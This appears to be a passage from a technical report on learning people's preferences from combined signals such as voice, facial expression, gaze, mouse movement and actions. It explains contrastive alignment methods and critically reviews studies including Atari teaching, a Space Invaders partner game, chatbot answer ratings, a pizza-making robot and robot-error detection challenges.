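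Baltrušaitis and colleagues recommend joint representations when every channel will be available in use, and coordinated ones when only one may be available. When a household robot plans, it has only the action channel, because its owner can't react to an action it hasn't taken yet. In a coordinated space, the network for actions can place the planned action near the reactions that similar actions have drawn before. A joint network would have to work with three of its four inputs empty. But a joint network can compute things that depend on two channels at once. Doing this with coordinated vectors requires another network on top, and works only if the vectors have kept the necessary information.

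The older way to coordinate two channels is *canonical correlation analysis*. It finds a weighted sum of the voice measurements and a weighted sum of the face measurements that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For instance, it might find that a mixture of loudness and pitch rises and falls with a mixture of brow and lip movements. A later version replaces the weighted sums with neural networks. Baltrušaitis and colleagues point out that these methods mostly capture what the channels have in common, and the newer methods have the same limitation.

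### Lining up the recordings

The channels have very different sampling rates. Knierim and colleagues processed speech at 22,050 samples a second, many times the rate of a camera or an eye tracker. The designer aligns the channels in time and cuts them into windows of perhaps a second or two, each containing voice, face, gaze and action data.

A common clock isn't enough, because people take time to react. In their grid game, where the agent moved every 1.25 seconds, Knierim and colleagues divided the credit for each "yes" or "no" among the three latest moves. They assumed that reaction times follow a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If 0.28 is a scale in seconds, the average delay is 0.56 seconds, and the probability of a delay shorter than t is

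F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/0.28) × exp(−t/0.28)

Suppose a teacher says "no" half a second after the latest move. That move gets F(0.5), or 53 per cent, of the blame. The move before it, made 1.75 seconds before the "no", gets F(1.75) − F(0.5), or 45 per cent, and the one before that gets about 1 per cent. If the microphone's clock ran half a second late, the latest move would get 87 per cent, so a small synchronisation error changes what the system learns.

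People also speak before the events they are describing. The person who played Atari games for Knierim and colleagues used words both to react to events and to anticipate them, so the team extended the window around each utterance by half a second in both directions. Gaze often moves before the hand, too. Each channel therefore probably needs its own time shift, which the designer can estimate by trying several and keeping the one that makes the channels easiest to match.

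### The contrastive loss

Each channel has its own network, called an encoder. The face encoder might take the intensity of every action unit during the window, and the gaze encoder might take the sequence of objects the person looked at. A final layer, called the projection, outputs a vector with the same number of values for every channel, say 128. The similarity of two vectors can then be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

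Training resembles an identity parade. The system takes the voice from one window and several faces, of which one comes from the same window and the others from windows chosen at random. The encoders should make the voice most similar to the right face. The usual *contrastive loss* for this task is InfoNCE, which Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, also use to estimate the mutual information between two vectors. If s₁ is the similarity to the matching face and s₂ to s_N are the similarities to the others, the loss is

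−log [ exp(s₁/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + … + exp(s_N/T)) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right face. It has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with similarity in place of reward and 1/T in place of β. The *temperature* T sets how much small differences in similarity affect this probability.

Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for the match and 0.1 and 0.0 for two mismatches, and T is 0.5. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The right face has a probability of 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the encoders couldn't distinguish the faces, the probability would be one third and the loss 1.10. If the 0.9 belonged to a wrong face and the 0.1 to the right one, the loss would be 1.91. Training makes many small changes to both encoders to lower the average loss.

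*Cross-Modal Coordination Across a Diverse Set of Input Modalities* (2024) takes a loss of this kind from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and extends it beyond two channels by applying it to pairs of channels. Voice, face, gaze and action form six such pairs.

Choosing the mismatches at random creates *false negatives*, pairs that the loss pushes apart although they belong together. If the owner cries out and winces at 8:02 and again at 8:10 because glasses touched, the loss pushes the first cry away from the second wince. Uneventful moments are an even bigger problem. In a batch of 64 windows, 50 might show a calm owner, so each calm voice has 49 calm faces that count as mismatches. If the encoders can't tell these faces apart, the loss for each calm voice can't fall below log 50, or about 3.9. They can lower it further only by using details such as the lighting or where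 the owner was sitting.

When a batch mixes people, the encoders can take another shortcut by matching a deep voice to a bearded face without learning anything about reactions. A designer can prevent this by drawing mismatched pairs from the same person, and can reduce false negatives by leaving out most of the calm windows. If labels are available, moments with the same label can count as matches.

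### From features to a reward

A space trained this way puts a sharp "no" near a frown but doesn't encode which reactions are good. The designer supplies this information by adding a *reward head*, a small network or weighted sum that turns a vector z into a reward R(z), and training it on explicit preferences between behaviours using the Boltzmann rule. The head has far fewer adjustable numbers than the encoders, so it should need far fewer answers from the owner.

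Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, used this two-stage method with 25 participants, who designed signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items, such as a signal that it has found one. Participants could search through 5,192 videos for the robot's screen, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. When a participant tried out some of the options on a page and ignored the rest, the researchers treated this as evidence about which options resembled each other in ways people care about.

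Their training objective, a *triplet loss*, takes two options from the same group, A and P, and one from the other group, N:

max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

Here d is the squared distance between two feature vectors. The loss is zero once N is farther from A than P is, by a margin of at least α. Dennler and colleagues then asked 42 other people to rank robot behaviours, and trained reward functions on those rankings. The new features captured people's preferences more completely than features learned without human data, and needed fewer rankings and dimensions.

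The study supports the idea that people's incidental behaviour can shape a feature space and that a few explicit answers can then supply the reward. But the robot produced all the videos, sounds and movements in the study. The only human signal was which options people chose to try, which is much less ambiguous than a frown.

### What alignment leaves out

Encoders trained to match channels to each other learn what the channels share, but they can lose information that only one channel carries. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves that when each channel consists of a shared part and an independent part of its own, the mutual information between the channels equals the information in the shared part alone. If the owner's gaze shows which glass matters and nothing in the voice is related to it, an encoder that discards this information will match gaze to voice just as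 well as one that keeps it.

Alignment can also lose synergy, the information that signals carry only in combination. In the two-mug example, which mug the person looks at is independent of whether they show liking, so alignment has nothing to learn, even though the two signals together determine the preference. But this independence comes from mixing cases where people prefer mug A with cases where they prefer mug B. For someone who always prefers A, looking at A always goes with showing liking, and the two channels match perfectly.

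The same applies to actions and reactions. Suppose half of a group of owners value speed and half value care. Stacking the glasses pleases the first half and annoys the second, so across the whole group the action doesn't predict the reaction. The encoders would learn only the reactions that nearly everybody shares, such as wincing at a crash, and miss the differences between people that a household robot most needs to learn. Training on one owner's recordings avoids this but leaves far less data. A system trained on many people could instead be given information about the person reacting, such as their earlier choices.

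Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, describe the loss mathematically. If the encoders keep only what the channels share, the information they lose about the answer Y is

I(X₁; Y | X₂) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

Each term is what one channel adds once the other is known. Liang and colleagues call both terms unique information, but that label fits the mug example poorly. Each channel there adds 1 bit once the other is known, so the formula gives a loss of 2 bits when only 1 bit could be lost. Neither their analysis nor the method they built on it accounts for synergy separately.

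In practice, alignment loses less information than the theory suggests. On artificial data, Liang and colleagues found that vectors trained by plain alignment kept about 12 bits of the shared information and about 4 bits of the information specific to each channel.

### How to keep the rest

*Factorised contrastive learning*, a method from Liang and colleagues, trains two vectors for each channel, one for the information it shares with the other channel and one for its private information. To train the private vector, the program contrasts each recording with an altered copy of itself and subtracts an estimate of what the other channel provides. The private vectors kept 7 to 8 bits of each channel's own information but also contained more than 9 bits of shared information, so the separation was far from complete.

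The method also has to separate relevant private information from irrelevant, since a microphone records the dishwasher as well as the owner's voice. This is straightforward with labels, but without them the designer has to alter the copies in ways that change only irrelevant details. For a picture of a car with a caption comparing it to a cheetah, Liang and colleagues flip the picture but don't crop it, because cropping might remove the highway that suggests speed.

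Labels made a large difference. On the 690 sarcasm clips of MUStARD, a simple classifier was right 53.5 per cent of the time with features from plain alignment, 55.8 per cent with features from the factorised method trained without labels, and 69.9 per cent when that method was trained with labels. An older method that used labels only when contrasting the two channels with each other reached 52.8 per cent, so it matters that the factorised method can also apply labels to each channel separately. Preference labels could help in the same way. A designer could add the reward head's error to the contrastive loss and train the encoders on both, so that they keep information that helps predict the owner's choices.

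Dufumier and colleagues' method, CoMM, instead combines the channels before comparing them. The program alters all the channels of one moment in two different ways, passes each version through a network that combines them, and trains the network so that the two joint vectors match. Any information that survives the alterations helps them match, whether or not the channels share it. The loss also compares each joint vector with a vector from each channel alone, which makes 2n + 1 comparisons for n channels, or nine for voice, face, gaze and action.

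The alterations again have to leave the answer unchanged. Mirroring the picture from an eye tracker would turn a look at mug A into a look at mug B and reverse the preference, although mirroring the face would do no harm. Changing the pitch of a recording could remove the signal the robot needs. Dufumier and colleagues found their method sensitive to the choice of alterations. When they left out cropping for either of two images, the network no longer learned any synergy.

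They tested for synergy with pairs of simple pictures, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one version, the two pictures always had the same shape, and a simple classifier had to read from the learned features either that shape (shared) or the texture of the first picture (unique). In the other, a secret rule linked each texture in the first picture to a colour in the second, and the classifier had to say whether a pair obeyed the rule. Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *SynCo*, compare the main methods on this test:

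| Method | Shared shape (chance 10%) | Texture of one picture (chance 10%) | Rule linking both (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alignment | 100.0 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| Alignment, plus contrast within each channel | 99.7 | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| Factorised contrastive learning | 99.8 | 62.5 | 46.5 |
| CoMM | 99.9 | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| COrAL | 99.7 | 91.4 | 73.9 |
| InfMasking | 99.9 | 89.1 | 76.1 |
| SynCo | 99.9 | 90.2 | 77.6 |

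COrAL and InfMasking both hide parts of the input during training, so that the network has to combine what is left. COrAL also keeps shared and private features in separate subspaces by requiring them to be at right angles, which may explain why it did best on the texture of one picture. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of these methods, describes another, SynIB, which penalises a network for making confident predictions when one channel is hidden. That penalty would suit the mug example, where a robot that can't see the person's gaze should not favour one mug over another.

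SynCo adds a step to CoMM. It uses a linear formula to predict the joint vector from the two channels' separate vectors, then subtracts the prediction from the joint vector. The remainder should depend mostly on the combination of the channels, so SynCo applies an extra contrastive loss to it. The remainder alone scored 87.2 per cent on the rule. It wasn't pure synergy, though, since a classifier could also read the shared shape from it 81.1 per cent of the time.

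A score of 50 per cent in the last column may reflect the linear classifier rather than missing information, because a linear formula can't compute "exclusive or" even from complete information. When Yarici and AlRegib replaced SynCo's linear formula with a small transformer, its prediction from the separate vectors scored 71.5 per cent, so the vectors still held much of the information the rule requires. A linear reward head would therefore be a poor choice for a robot that uses separate gaze and face vectors.

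The test is also easier than the mug example in one respect. The networks were trained only on pairs that obeyed the rule, so texture and colour were strongly related. In the mug example, gaze and expression have no such relation for an unlabelled method to find. Such a method can at most keep both in the joint vector, so that a model can later learn from labels how to combine them.

On real recordings the ranking is similar but the differences are smaller. For the sarcasm clips, Yarici and AlRegib report 64.6 per cent for CoMM, 66.1 for COrAL and 67.0 for SynCo in a September 2026 preprint that was still under review. Scores varied by more than a point between training runs. When Dufumier and colleagues trained CoMM further with labels, it reached 70.4 per cent. Methods without labels therefore score almost as well on sarcasm as those with labels, but none of these tests involved a person's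 preferences.

### Dominant channels and gaps between channels

Training a joint network may favour whichever channel makes the labels easiest to predict. Once the words alone predict most of the labels, the errors are small, so the face encoder gets little further correction. Designers often respond by training the weaker channel to match the stronger one's predictions.

Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Multimodal Negative Learning* that training one channel to agree with another can introduce errors. They followed examples in which video had given the right answer and audio the wrong one. As they trained the video network to agree with the audio, it began to get these examples wrong too. A second channel is most valuable in such cases, so making the channels agree removes much of the reason for having two.

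As an alternative, Gong and colleagues use the stronger channel to train the weaker one only on how likely the wrong answers are relative to each other. Suppose an owner is annoyed, and the possible labels are annoyed, neutral and pleased. The voice network gives "neutral" a much higher probability than "pleased", while the face network gives the two similar probabilities. An extra loss trains the face network to treat "pleased" as the less likely mistake, and it learns the correct answer from the label as usual. For each example, the program picks the stronger channel by comparing the probability each gives the right answer and how far that answer is ahead of the next. Gong and colleagues report better robustness to noise. The method needs labels, and it wouldn't help with only two possible answers, such as speed and care, because there would be just one wrong answer and nothing to rank.

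A coordinated space has a different weakness, which is that matching vectors may remain far apart. Subtracting the same amount from every similarity doesn't change the InfoNCE loss. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0 give a loss of 0.31, and so do 0.4, −0.4 and −0.5. All the voice vectors can therefore lie in one region and all the face vectors in another, and a reward head trained on voices might then give meaningless scores to faces. If the gap between the regions is roughly the same everywhere, subtracting each channel's average vector from that channel's vectors should remove most of it.

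The gap is a problem even in systems with far more data than any robot will get from its owner. In *Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment*, Zhao, Luan and colleagues still find a substantial gap between images and texts in CLIP. They reduce it by having a multimodal language model judge which images and texts fit together, then training on those judgments. They report large improvements in finding the right text for an image and the reverse. But the "preferences" in their title are the language model's rankings, not human preferences, and nobody has shown that such a model could judge equally well which frown goes with which tone of voice.

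### Missing channels and scarce recordings

The owner may leave the camera's view or say nothing, so the networks should learn from incomplete recordings as well as complete ones. *UrbanFusion* (2025), which learns features of places, describes the ideal as a model that keeps shared, unique and synergistic information and works with any subset of channels. CoMM partly meets this ideal because its loss includes versions of each moment with all but one channel blanked out. But training can't restore synergistic information when one of the channels it depends on is missing.

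Recordings with all four channels are harder to get than these methods assume. Liang and colleagues used collections of filmed speech that range from the 690 clips of MUStARD to about 23,000 videos in MOSEI. These have features from text, sound and video, and labels for sentiment, emotion, humour or sarcasm. Adding gaze and action would require recording people with an eye tracker while they did a task or watched a robot do one, and finding out what they wanted.

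The pairwise loss partly avoids this problem because it needs only two channels at a time. One set of recordings could align voice with face, and another could align face with gaze, which would bring voice and gaze into the same space without recording them together. But this can only transfer what the pairs share, so it misses any synergy between voice and gaze.

None of CoMM, SynCo or factorised contrastive learning has been tested with all four channels. Dufumier and colleagues added a third channel in two tests. Accuracy at detecting humour rose from 63.1 per cent with images and text to 64.6 per cent with the third channel, and accuracy at predicting a robot's contact with an object rose from 88.1 to 94.2 per cent. In an Atari experiment on people teaching machines, Knierim and colleagues combined voice and demonstrations, and left gaze and facial expressions to future work.

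### Voice and demonstrations in three Atari games

One person played Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders for ten minutes each, after some practice. The player could say only "yes" and "no", and knew that the program would learn from both the keystrokes and the voice, including its pitch and intensity. As in the grid game, "no" was generally louder than "yes". Average pitch didn't distinguish the two words, but it was related to how many points the player gained around the time of speaking:

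| Game | Correlation of pitch with points, "yes" | Correlation of pitch with points, "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 |

A higher "yes" tended to go with a larger gain, and a higher "no" with a worse result. The correlations for Ms. Pac-Man were not statistically significant, but the other four correlations were.

Knierim and colleagues used these findings to extend T-REX, an existing method that learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX adds up the predicted rewards in two stretches of play and trains the network to give the better one a higher total, again using the Boltzmann rule. The team added a second term, the *contrastive audio loss*. It takes two stretches, m and n, during which the player said the same word. If R_m and R_n are their predicted total rewards and p_m and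 p_n the average pitches, then

similarity(m, n) = 1 / (1 + |R_m − R_n|)

T(m, n) = T₀ + |p_m − p_n|

loss = −log [ exp(similarity(m, n) / T(m, n)) / Σ exp(similarity(k₀, k₁) / T(k₀, k₁)) ]

The sum runs over pairs in which one stretch has a "yes" and the other a "no". T₀ is a small constant that keeps the temperature above zero. The program rescales the pitch differences within each batch.

The numerator pulls the predicted rewards of two "yes" stretches together, and the denominator pushes those of a "yes" and a "no" apart. The difference in pitch between two stretches controls how strongly, because it sets T, the number their similarity is divided by. Suppose two "yes" stretches have predicted totals of 3 and 4, which gives a similarity of 0.5. If their pitches are close and T is 0.5, the exponent is 1. If their pitches are further apart and T is 1, the exponent is 0.5, and a change in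 similarity has half as much effect on it.

This is much simpler than a space of feature vectors, because the program compares only the predicted reward, a single number, and the voice never passes through an encoder. The word determines which stretches of the game belong together, so two good moments don't become false negatives, as they would with random mismatches. But the loss uses only the size of the difference between rewards, so it would be the same if "yes" meant bad and "no" meant good. The ranked demonstrations have to determine which word goes with higher reward. The loss also doesn't require a high-pitched "yes" to have a larger reward than a low-pitched one, although the researchers found that pattern.

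The team then trained agents on the learned rewards and let each play 30 games. The average scores, with standard errors, were as follows:

| Game | T-REX | T-REX with the audio loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414 ± 15 | 663 ± 121 |
| Seaquest | 679 ± 14 | 704 ± 6 |
| Space Invaders | 1,235 ± 102 | 1,781 ± 128 |

The scores rose by 60, 4 and 44 per cent. Only the gain in Space Invaders is clearly larger than the variation between games, at more than three times its standard error. Knierim and colleagues also trained each agent from three random starting points and reported only the best result. This inflates the scores of both methods, but it inflates the more variable method's scores more, and in Ms. Pac-Man the scores varied far more with the audio loss than without it. Because there was only one player, the results also can't show whether the same settings would suit anyone else's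 voice.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of pitch and words. That would have required a version with the same words and a fixed temperature. The largest percentage gain came in Ms. Pac-Man, where pitch was least related to the points. If that gain is real, it probably came mostly from knowing when the player said "yes" and when they said "no".

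## Does combining channels predict real people's preferences better?

Combining channels probably does predict real people's preferences better, but the gains so far are small, and no study has measured them cleanly. Much of the work described above can't answer the question. Knierim and colleagues studied only one Atari player, MAVRL's gains came from simulated feedback, EMPATHIC used only the face, and GazeReward estimated gaze from text. A few other studies have recorded dozens or hundreds of people and compared predictions with and without an extra signal.

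Researchers can credit a gain to the extra channel only if they change nothing else. They need to keep the same people, type of model and amount of tuning, and make all their choices before they look at the test data. Most of the studies below fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Faces in a game of Space Invaders

Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, recorded people playing an online version of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. The player and the partner started on opposite sides of the screen, each with their own enemies to shoot. The partner crossed over to help twice before clearing its own side in one game, and only after clearing it in the other. Everybody played both games, in varying order, and then said whether they preferred the early helper, the late helper or neither.

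The researchers recruited 360 people and kept 194, after dropping those who withdrew, had a poor connection or had too little webcam video. They didn't ask participants to be expressive or to cooperate, so the facial expressions are implicit feedback in this report's sense. Of the 194, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference.

Candon and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict that final answer. The baseline used a questionnaire that participants filled in after each game, with items on how competent, warm or annoying the partner was. The team then added 59 measurements per game from the webcam, covering the average, maximum and variability of 17 action units and how much the head and eyes moved. In some versions, they separated the moments around the partner's visits from the rest of the game, because a grimace might be a reaction to the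 player's own mistakes.

The score was *macro-F1*. For each of the three answers, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of people with that answer whom it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. A program that always guessed "late" would have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1 for that answer, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 for the other two would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be 0.25. Guessing at random in proportion to how often each answer was the true one gave a macro-F1 of 0.33.

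| Classifier | Questionnaire | Questionnaire and webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Three classifiers improved, but a fourth, which predicts each person's answer from the most similar people in the data, got worse. Candon and colleagues suspect that outliers or the large number of webcam measurements caused the decline.

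These gains may be partly due to chance, because each figure is the best of several versions. The team could enter the questionnaire in four ways (all items or a selection, with the two games side by side or subtracted). They also had four ways of arranging the webcam data and five levels of compression, so the combined input had up to 80 versions, against four for the questionnaire alone. Suppose the choice of version made no real difference and the scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of four would then be about 0.02 above the average, and the best of 80 about 0.05 above it. That difference of about 0.03 would account for half of the gain in the first row and nearly all of the gains in the next two.

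The team trained each classifier on 193 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 194, so no person's answer was used to train the classifier that predicted it. But the researchers picked the best version by its score on the same 194 people and had no separate group to confirm it on. The agreement between three classifiers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three used the same participants and measurements. On the other hand, Candon and colleagues tuned the classifiers' settings on the questionnaire data and kept those settings for the combination, which may have made the combination less accurate than it could have been.

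Context raised the scores further. With information from the game, such as how long the partner spent on each side and how many lives were left, the support vector machine reached 0.60. The random forest reached 0.59 when it also had information about the participants, such as their personality and how often they played video games. The experiment can't confirm that a face is easier to interpret when the system knows what is happening, though the two-mug example gives a reason to expect this. Nobody tested the questionnaire and the game data without the faces, so the game data might explain the whole rise from 0.56 to 0.60, even if it didn't make the faces easier to interpret.

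No one tested the facial measurements without the questionnaire either. A household robot would usually have to do without one, since an owner who could fill in a questionnaire about the robot's behaviour could as easily say which behaviour they preferred. In one of the random forests, the two most important inputs were the questionnaire items on whether participants liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying they found it. The fourth and fifth were mixtures of webcam measurements, in which blinking, raised outer brows and lip movements played a large part. The classifier therefore did use the faces, but an input can affect a fitted model without improving its predictions for new people.

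### Mouse and gaze while reading a chatbot's answers

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studies people reading answers from language models. Its dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker chose a topic they had probably heard of but didn't know well, asked one or two chatbots at least three questions and rated the answers. Ten times a second, the study recorded the position of the mouse and WebGazer's estimate of where the worker was looking. Mouse movement is an action that people take for their own purposes, though it isn't one of this report's four main channels.

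The main test used 695 comparisons in which a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. Language models that judged from the text alone did little better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53 per cent of the time without training on these workers' choices, and three smaller models trained on those choices reached about 55 or 56 per cent. The answers came from capable chatbots and seldom contained obvious errors, so the text gave few clues about which one a worker would prefer.

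Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on measurements of reading behaviour, including how long the worker spent on each answer and the furthest character they reached. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into. The forest predicted the preferred answer correctly 64.2 per cent of the time, about nine percentage points better than the text-only models.

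Some of this gain is doubtful. Before testing, the researchers trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 measurements it relied on most. They then split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, so the answers in the test parts had already influenced which measurements were kept. A measurement that matched people's choices by chance was more likely to be kept, and the same chance matches would then have raised the test accuracy. With all the measurements and no selection, the accuracy was 60.7 per cent. Dropping useless measurements can also produce a real improvement, so the method's true accuracy may lie between that figure and the reported one. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the selection within each training set.

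The comparison also changes both the channel and the type of model. In a fairer comparison, Chang and colleagues gave one of the text models the 50 measurements as extra text. Its accuracy rose from 55.5 to 59.0 per cent, though this gain also includes any benefit from the selection. Some measurements cover the whole session, including the time when workers were entering their judgments. Like the last glance in the image-choice experiment, these may partly reflect a decision the worker had already made.

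To see which channel mattered, the team removed each one:

| Source of the predicted preference | Accuracy on 695 pairs | Gain in quality after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| The workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Adding the mouse to gaze improved accuracy by 3.3 points, while adding gaze to the mouse improved it by 1.5. If two predictors disagree on one pair in five, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of √(0.2/695), or 1.7 points. The gain from adding the mouse is therefore about two standard errors, and the gain from adding gaze is less than one. It would take about 3,600 comparisons for a gain of 1.5 points to equal two standard errors.

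The mouse was useful largely because long answers didn't fit in their boxes. Workers had to move the mouse over the text to scroll, so its position followed their eyes closely. On short answers, the mouse could rest anywhere, and the forest relied more on gaze. In terms of the decomposition above, the channels are probably more redundant for long answers, with gaze adding more unique information for short ones. On a page without scrolling boxes, the mouse might be a poor guide. WebGazer's large errors also put gaze at a disadvantage, so a laboratory eye tracker might have changed the ranking.

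The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. They first trained each model on all the chatbots' answers, then applied a form of *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer of each pair and less likely to produce the other. Before and after this second step, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the models' answers to 300 new questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The gains are the differences between those scores, averaged over all eight models, and each has a standard error of about 0.05.

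Mouse and gaze data together predicted the workers' choices more accurately than mouse data alone, but the mouse alone produced the largest gain from training. The paper's abstract reports both an accuracy of 64 per cent, which comes from the version with both channels, and a near-tripling of the gain, from 0.12 to 0.35, which comes from the version without gaze. Adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model had learned from noise in the gaze data, which harmed the longer answers. With the mouse alone, the gain was 0.22 for short answers and 0.43 for long ones, which fits the explanation about scrolling.

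Training on the workers' stated choices did no better than training on the text model's guesses. This seems odd, since the other versions were all meant to predict those choices. The reason may be that the guesses came with a level of confidence, so the program could give more weight to the clear cases during training, while the stated choices had none. Training on the stated choices might have worked better if the workers had also rated how sure they were.

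Moreover, the improvement was in quality as scored by GPT-4.1-mini. The experiment didn't test whether any of the 59 workers would like the new answers better. In a small check, paid annotators compared one of the eight models before and after training with both channels, on 30 questions, and gave the trained model significantly higher overall scores. However, two annotators who scored the same answers agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.25), and none of the annotators judged the version without gaze.

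### Making pizza with a robot

The third study, *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines a person's own actions with their explicit feedback. A robot arm fetches ingredients and a person puts them on a pizza. Both know the recipe, but the robot doesn't know how the person wants to work. Some people want the cheese on before the sauce, and some want no more than one or two containers on the table at once. Eight weights, w, represent these preferences.

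The method, called PIE, assumes that the same weights apply to both partners. The reward for an action a is

R(a) = progress towards the pizza + c × (w · φ(a))

where φ(a) lists which preferences the action respects and c sets how much they count. The person and the robot have different actions, and so different versions of φ, but they share w. If the person puts the cheese on first, this is evidence that they also want the robot to bring it first.

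Each action the person takes counts as a choice from all the actions available at that moment, under the Boltzmann rule with R(a) as the reward. The person can also press one of two buttons to approve or reject what the robot has just done. Approval counts as choosing the robot's action over all its alternatives. Rejection means that one of those alternatives would have been better, so the probability of rejection is 1 minus the probability of approval.

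Suppose the robot is considering two values for the weight on "cheese first", +1 and −1, with β and c both 1. The person could add cheese or sauce, and both would help the pizza equally. They add the cheese, which has a probability of 0.73 if the weight is +1 and 0.27 if it is −1, so the odds move to 2.7 to 1 in favour of +1. On the next pizza, the robot could fetch cheese, sauce or olives. It fetches the sauce, and the person presses "reject". The probability of a rejection is 0.79 if the weight is +1 and 0.58 if it is −1, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4, to 3.7 to 1. The rejection is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether the person wanted the cheese or the olives.

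Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 people, who each made ten pizzas and pressed a button after every robot action. Averaged over three levels of β, the distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with the person's actions alone and 0.15 with both. The combination had about twice as much feedback as either source, as in MAVRL's main experiment. The comparison seems reasonable here, because a person who is making pizza anyway provides the extra evidence without extra effort.

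The simulations also tested wrong assumptions about β. When the robot assumed the wrong value for the person's own actions, the error rose significantly, and it rose most when the robot overestimated people's consistency. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that it is safer to assume a weak signal. A wrong β for the buttons raised the average error less, from 0.10 to 0.12. The error was highest when both values were wrong.

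One of the three levels in the main simulation contained a mistake of this kind. At β = 0.1, the robot treated the button presses as almost random, though the simulated people always pressed the correct button. The error with buttons alone was 0.44 at this level, the highest of any condition. Some of the combination's average advantage over buttons therefore comes from a mistake the researchers built in. But the combination also had significantly lower errors than either source alone when β was 1 or 10.

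In the test with people, 21 participants, most of them students, each made a practice pizza and then three more with the robot. They chose their preference from a list, so the researchers knew the right answer. A second, table-top robot occasionally reminded them to use the buttons. The researchers used the practice pizza to estimate a separate β for each participant's actions and button presses. They ran the learning program on the recordings afterwards, so the robot did not adapt during the sessions and participants had no chance to stop correcting a robot that had learned their preference.

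| Source | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| The person's own actions | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The combination had the smallest error, but the overall difference between the three conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The second column shows how often a robot following the learned weights would fail to choose the best available action, which matters more to someone who has to work with the robot. By this measure, the person's actions did slightly better alone than with the buttons, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A robot that has only buttons would therefore probably benefit from watching its partner's actions, but the study gives little reason to add buttons to a robot that already watches.

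All the errors were several times larger than in the simulations. Participants made fewer pizzas, and real people press buttons less often and less reliably than simulated ones. A more basic risk is the assumption that people want the robot to work as they do, which neither test could check. Participants chose preferences that applied to the whole team. An owner who carries all the glasses at once might trust their own hands but still want the robot to carry one at a time.

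### Detecting a robot's mistakes

In the ERR@HRI challenges, research teams compete at an easier task, detecting a robot's mistakes from people's behaviour. A robot that interrupts somebody has made a mistake whatever that person's tastes are, so a system needs only the sign of a reaction and can learn it from many people. All three challenges tested the systems on people who weren't in the training data.

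Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, released measurements of the face, voice and posture of 23 employees who talked to a robot coach at work over four weeks. The organisers' own neural networks had a macro-F1 of 0.54 for detecting the robot's mistakes and 0.57 for detecting moments when the user seemed awkward, which the organisers describe as slightly above chance. The network that detected mistakes was right 71 per cent of the time, but mistakes took up only 17 per cent of the test recordings, so a program that never reported one would have been right about 83 per cent of the time.

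*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The data included facial action units, head movements, the sound of the voices and a numerical summary of the words. The organisers' program had to find two kinds of error. It detected 40 per cent of the moments when the robot departed from its design, with 163 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.24. It also detected 29 per cent of the moments when users interrupted to correct the robot, with 97 false alarms. The paper gives two F1 scores for the second task, 0.13 and 0.29. The lower one fits the other figures, because a detection rate of 29.03 per cent would be 9 errors out of 31, which gives an F1 of 0.13 with 97 false alarms.

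Cao and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to users not reacting to every error. Combining cameras and microphones can't help when there is no reaction to record. Their data also included who was speaking when, so a program could detect some failures, such as the robot not replying, from the silence rather than from the user's reaction.

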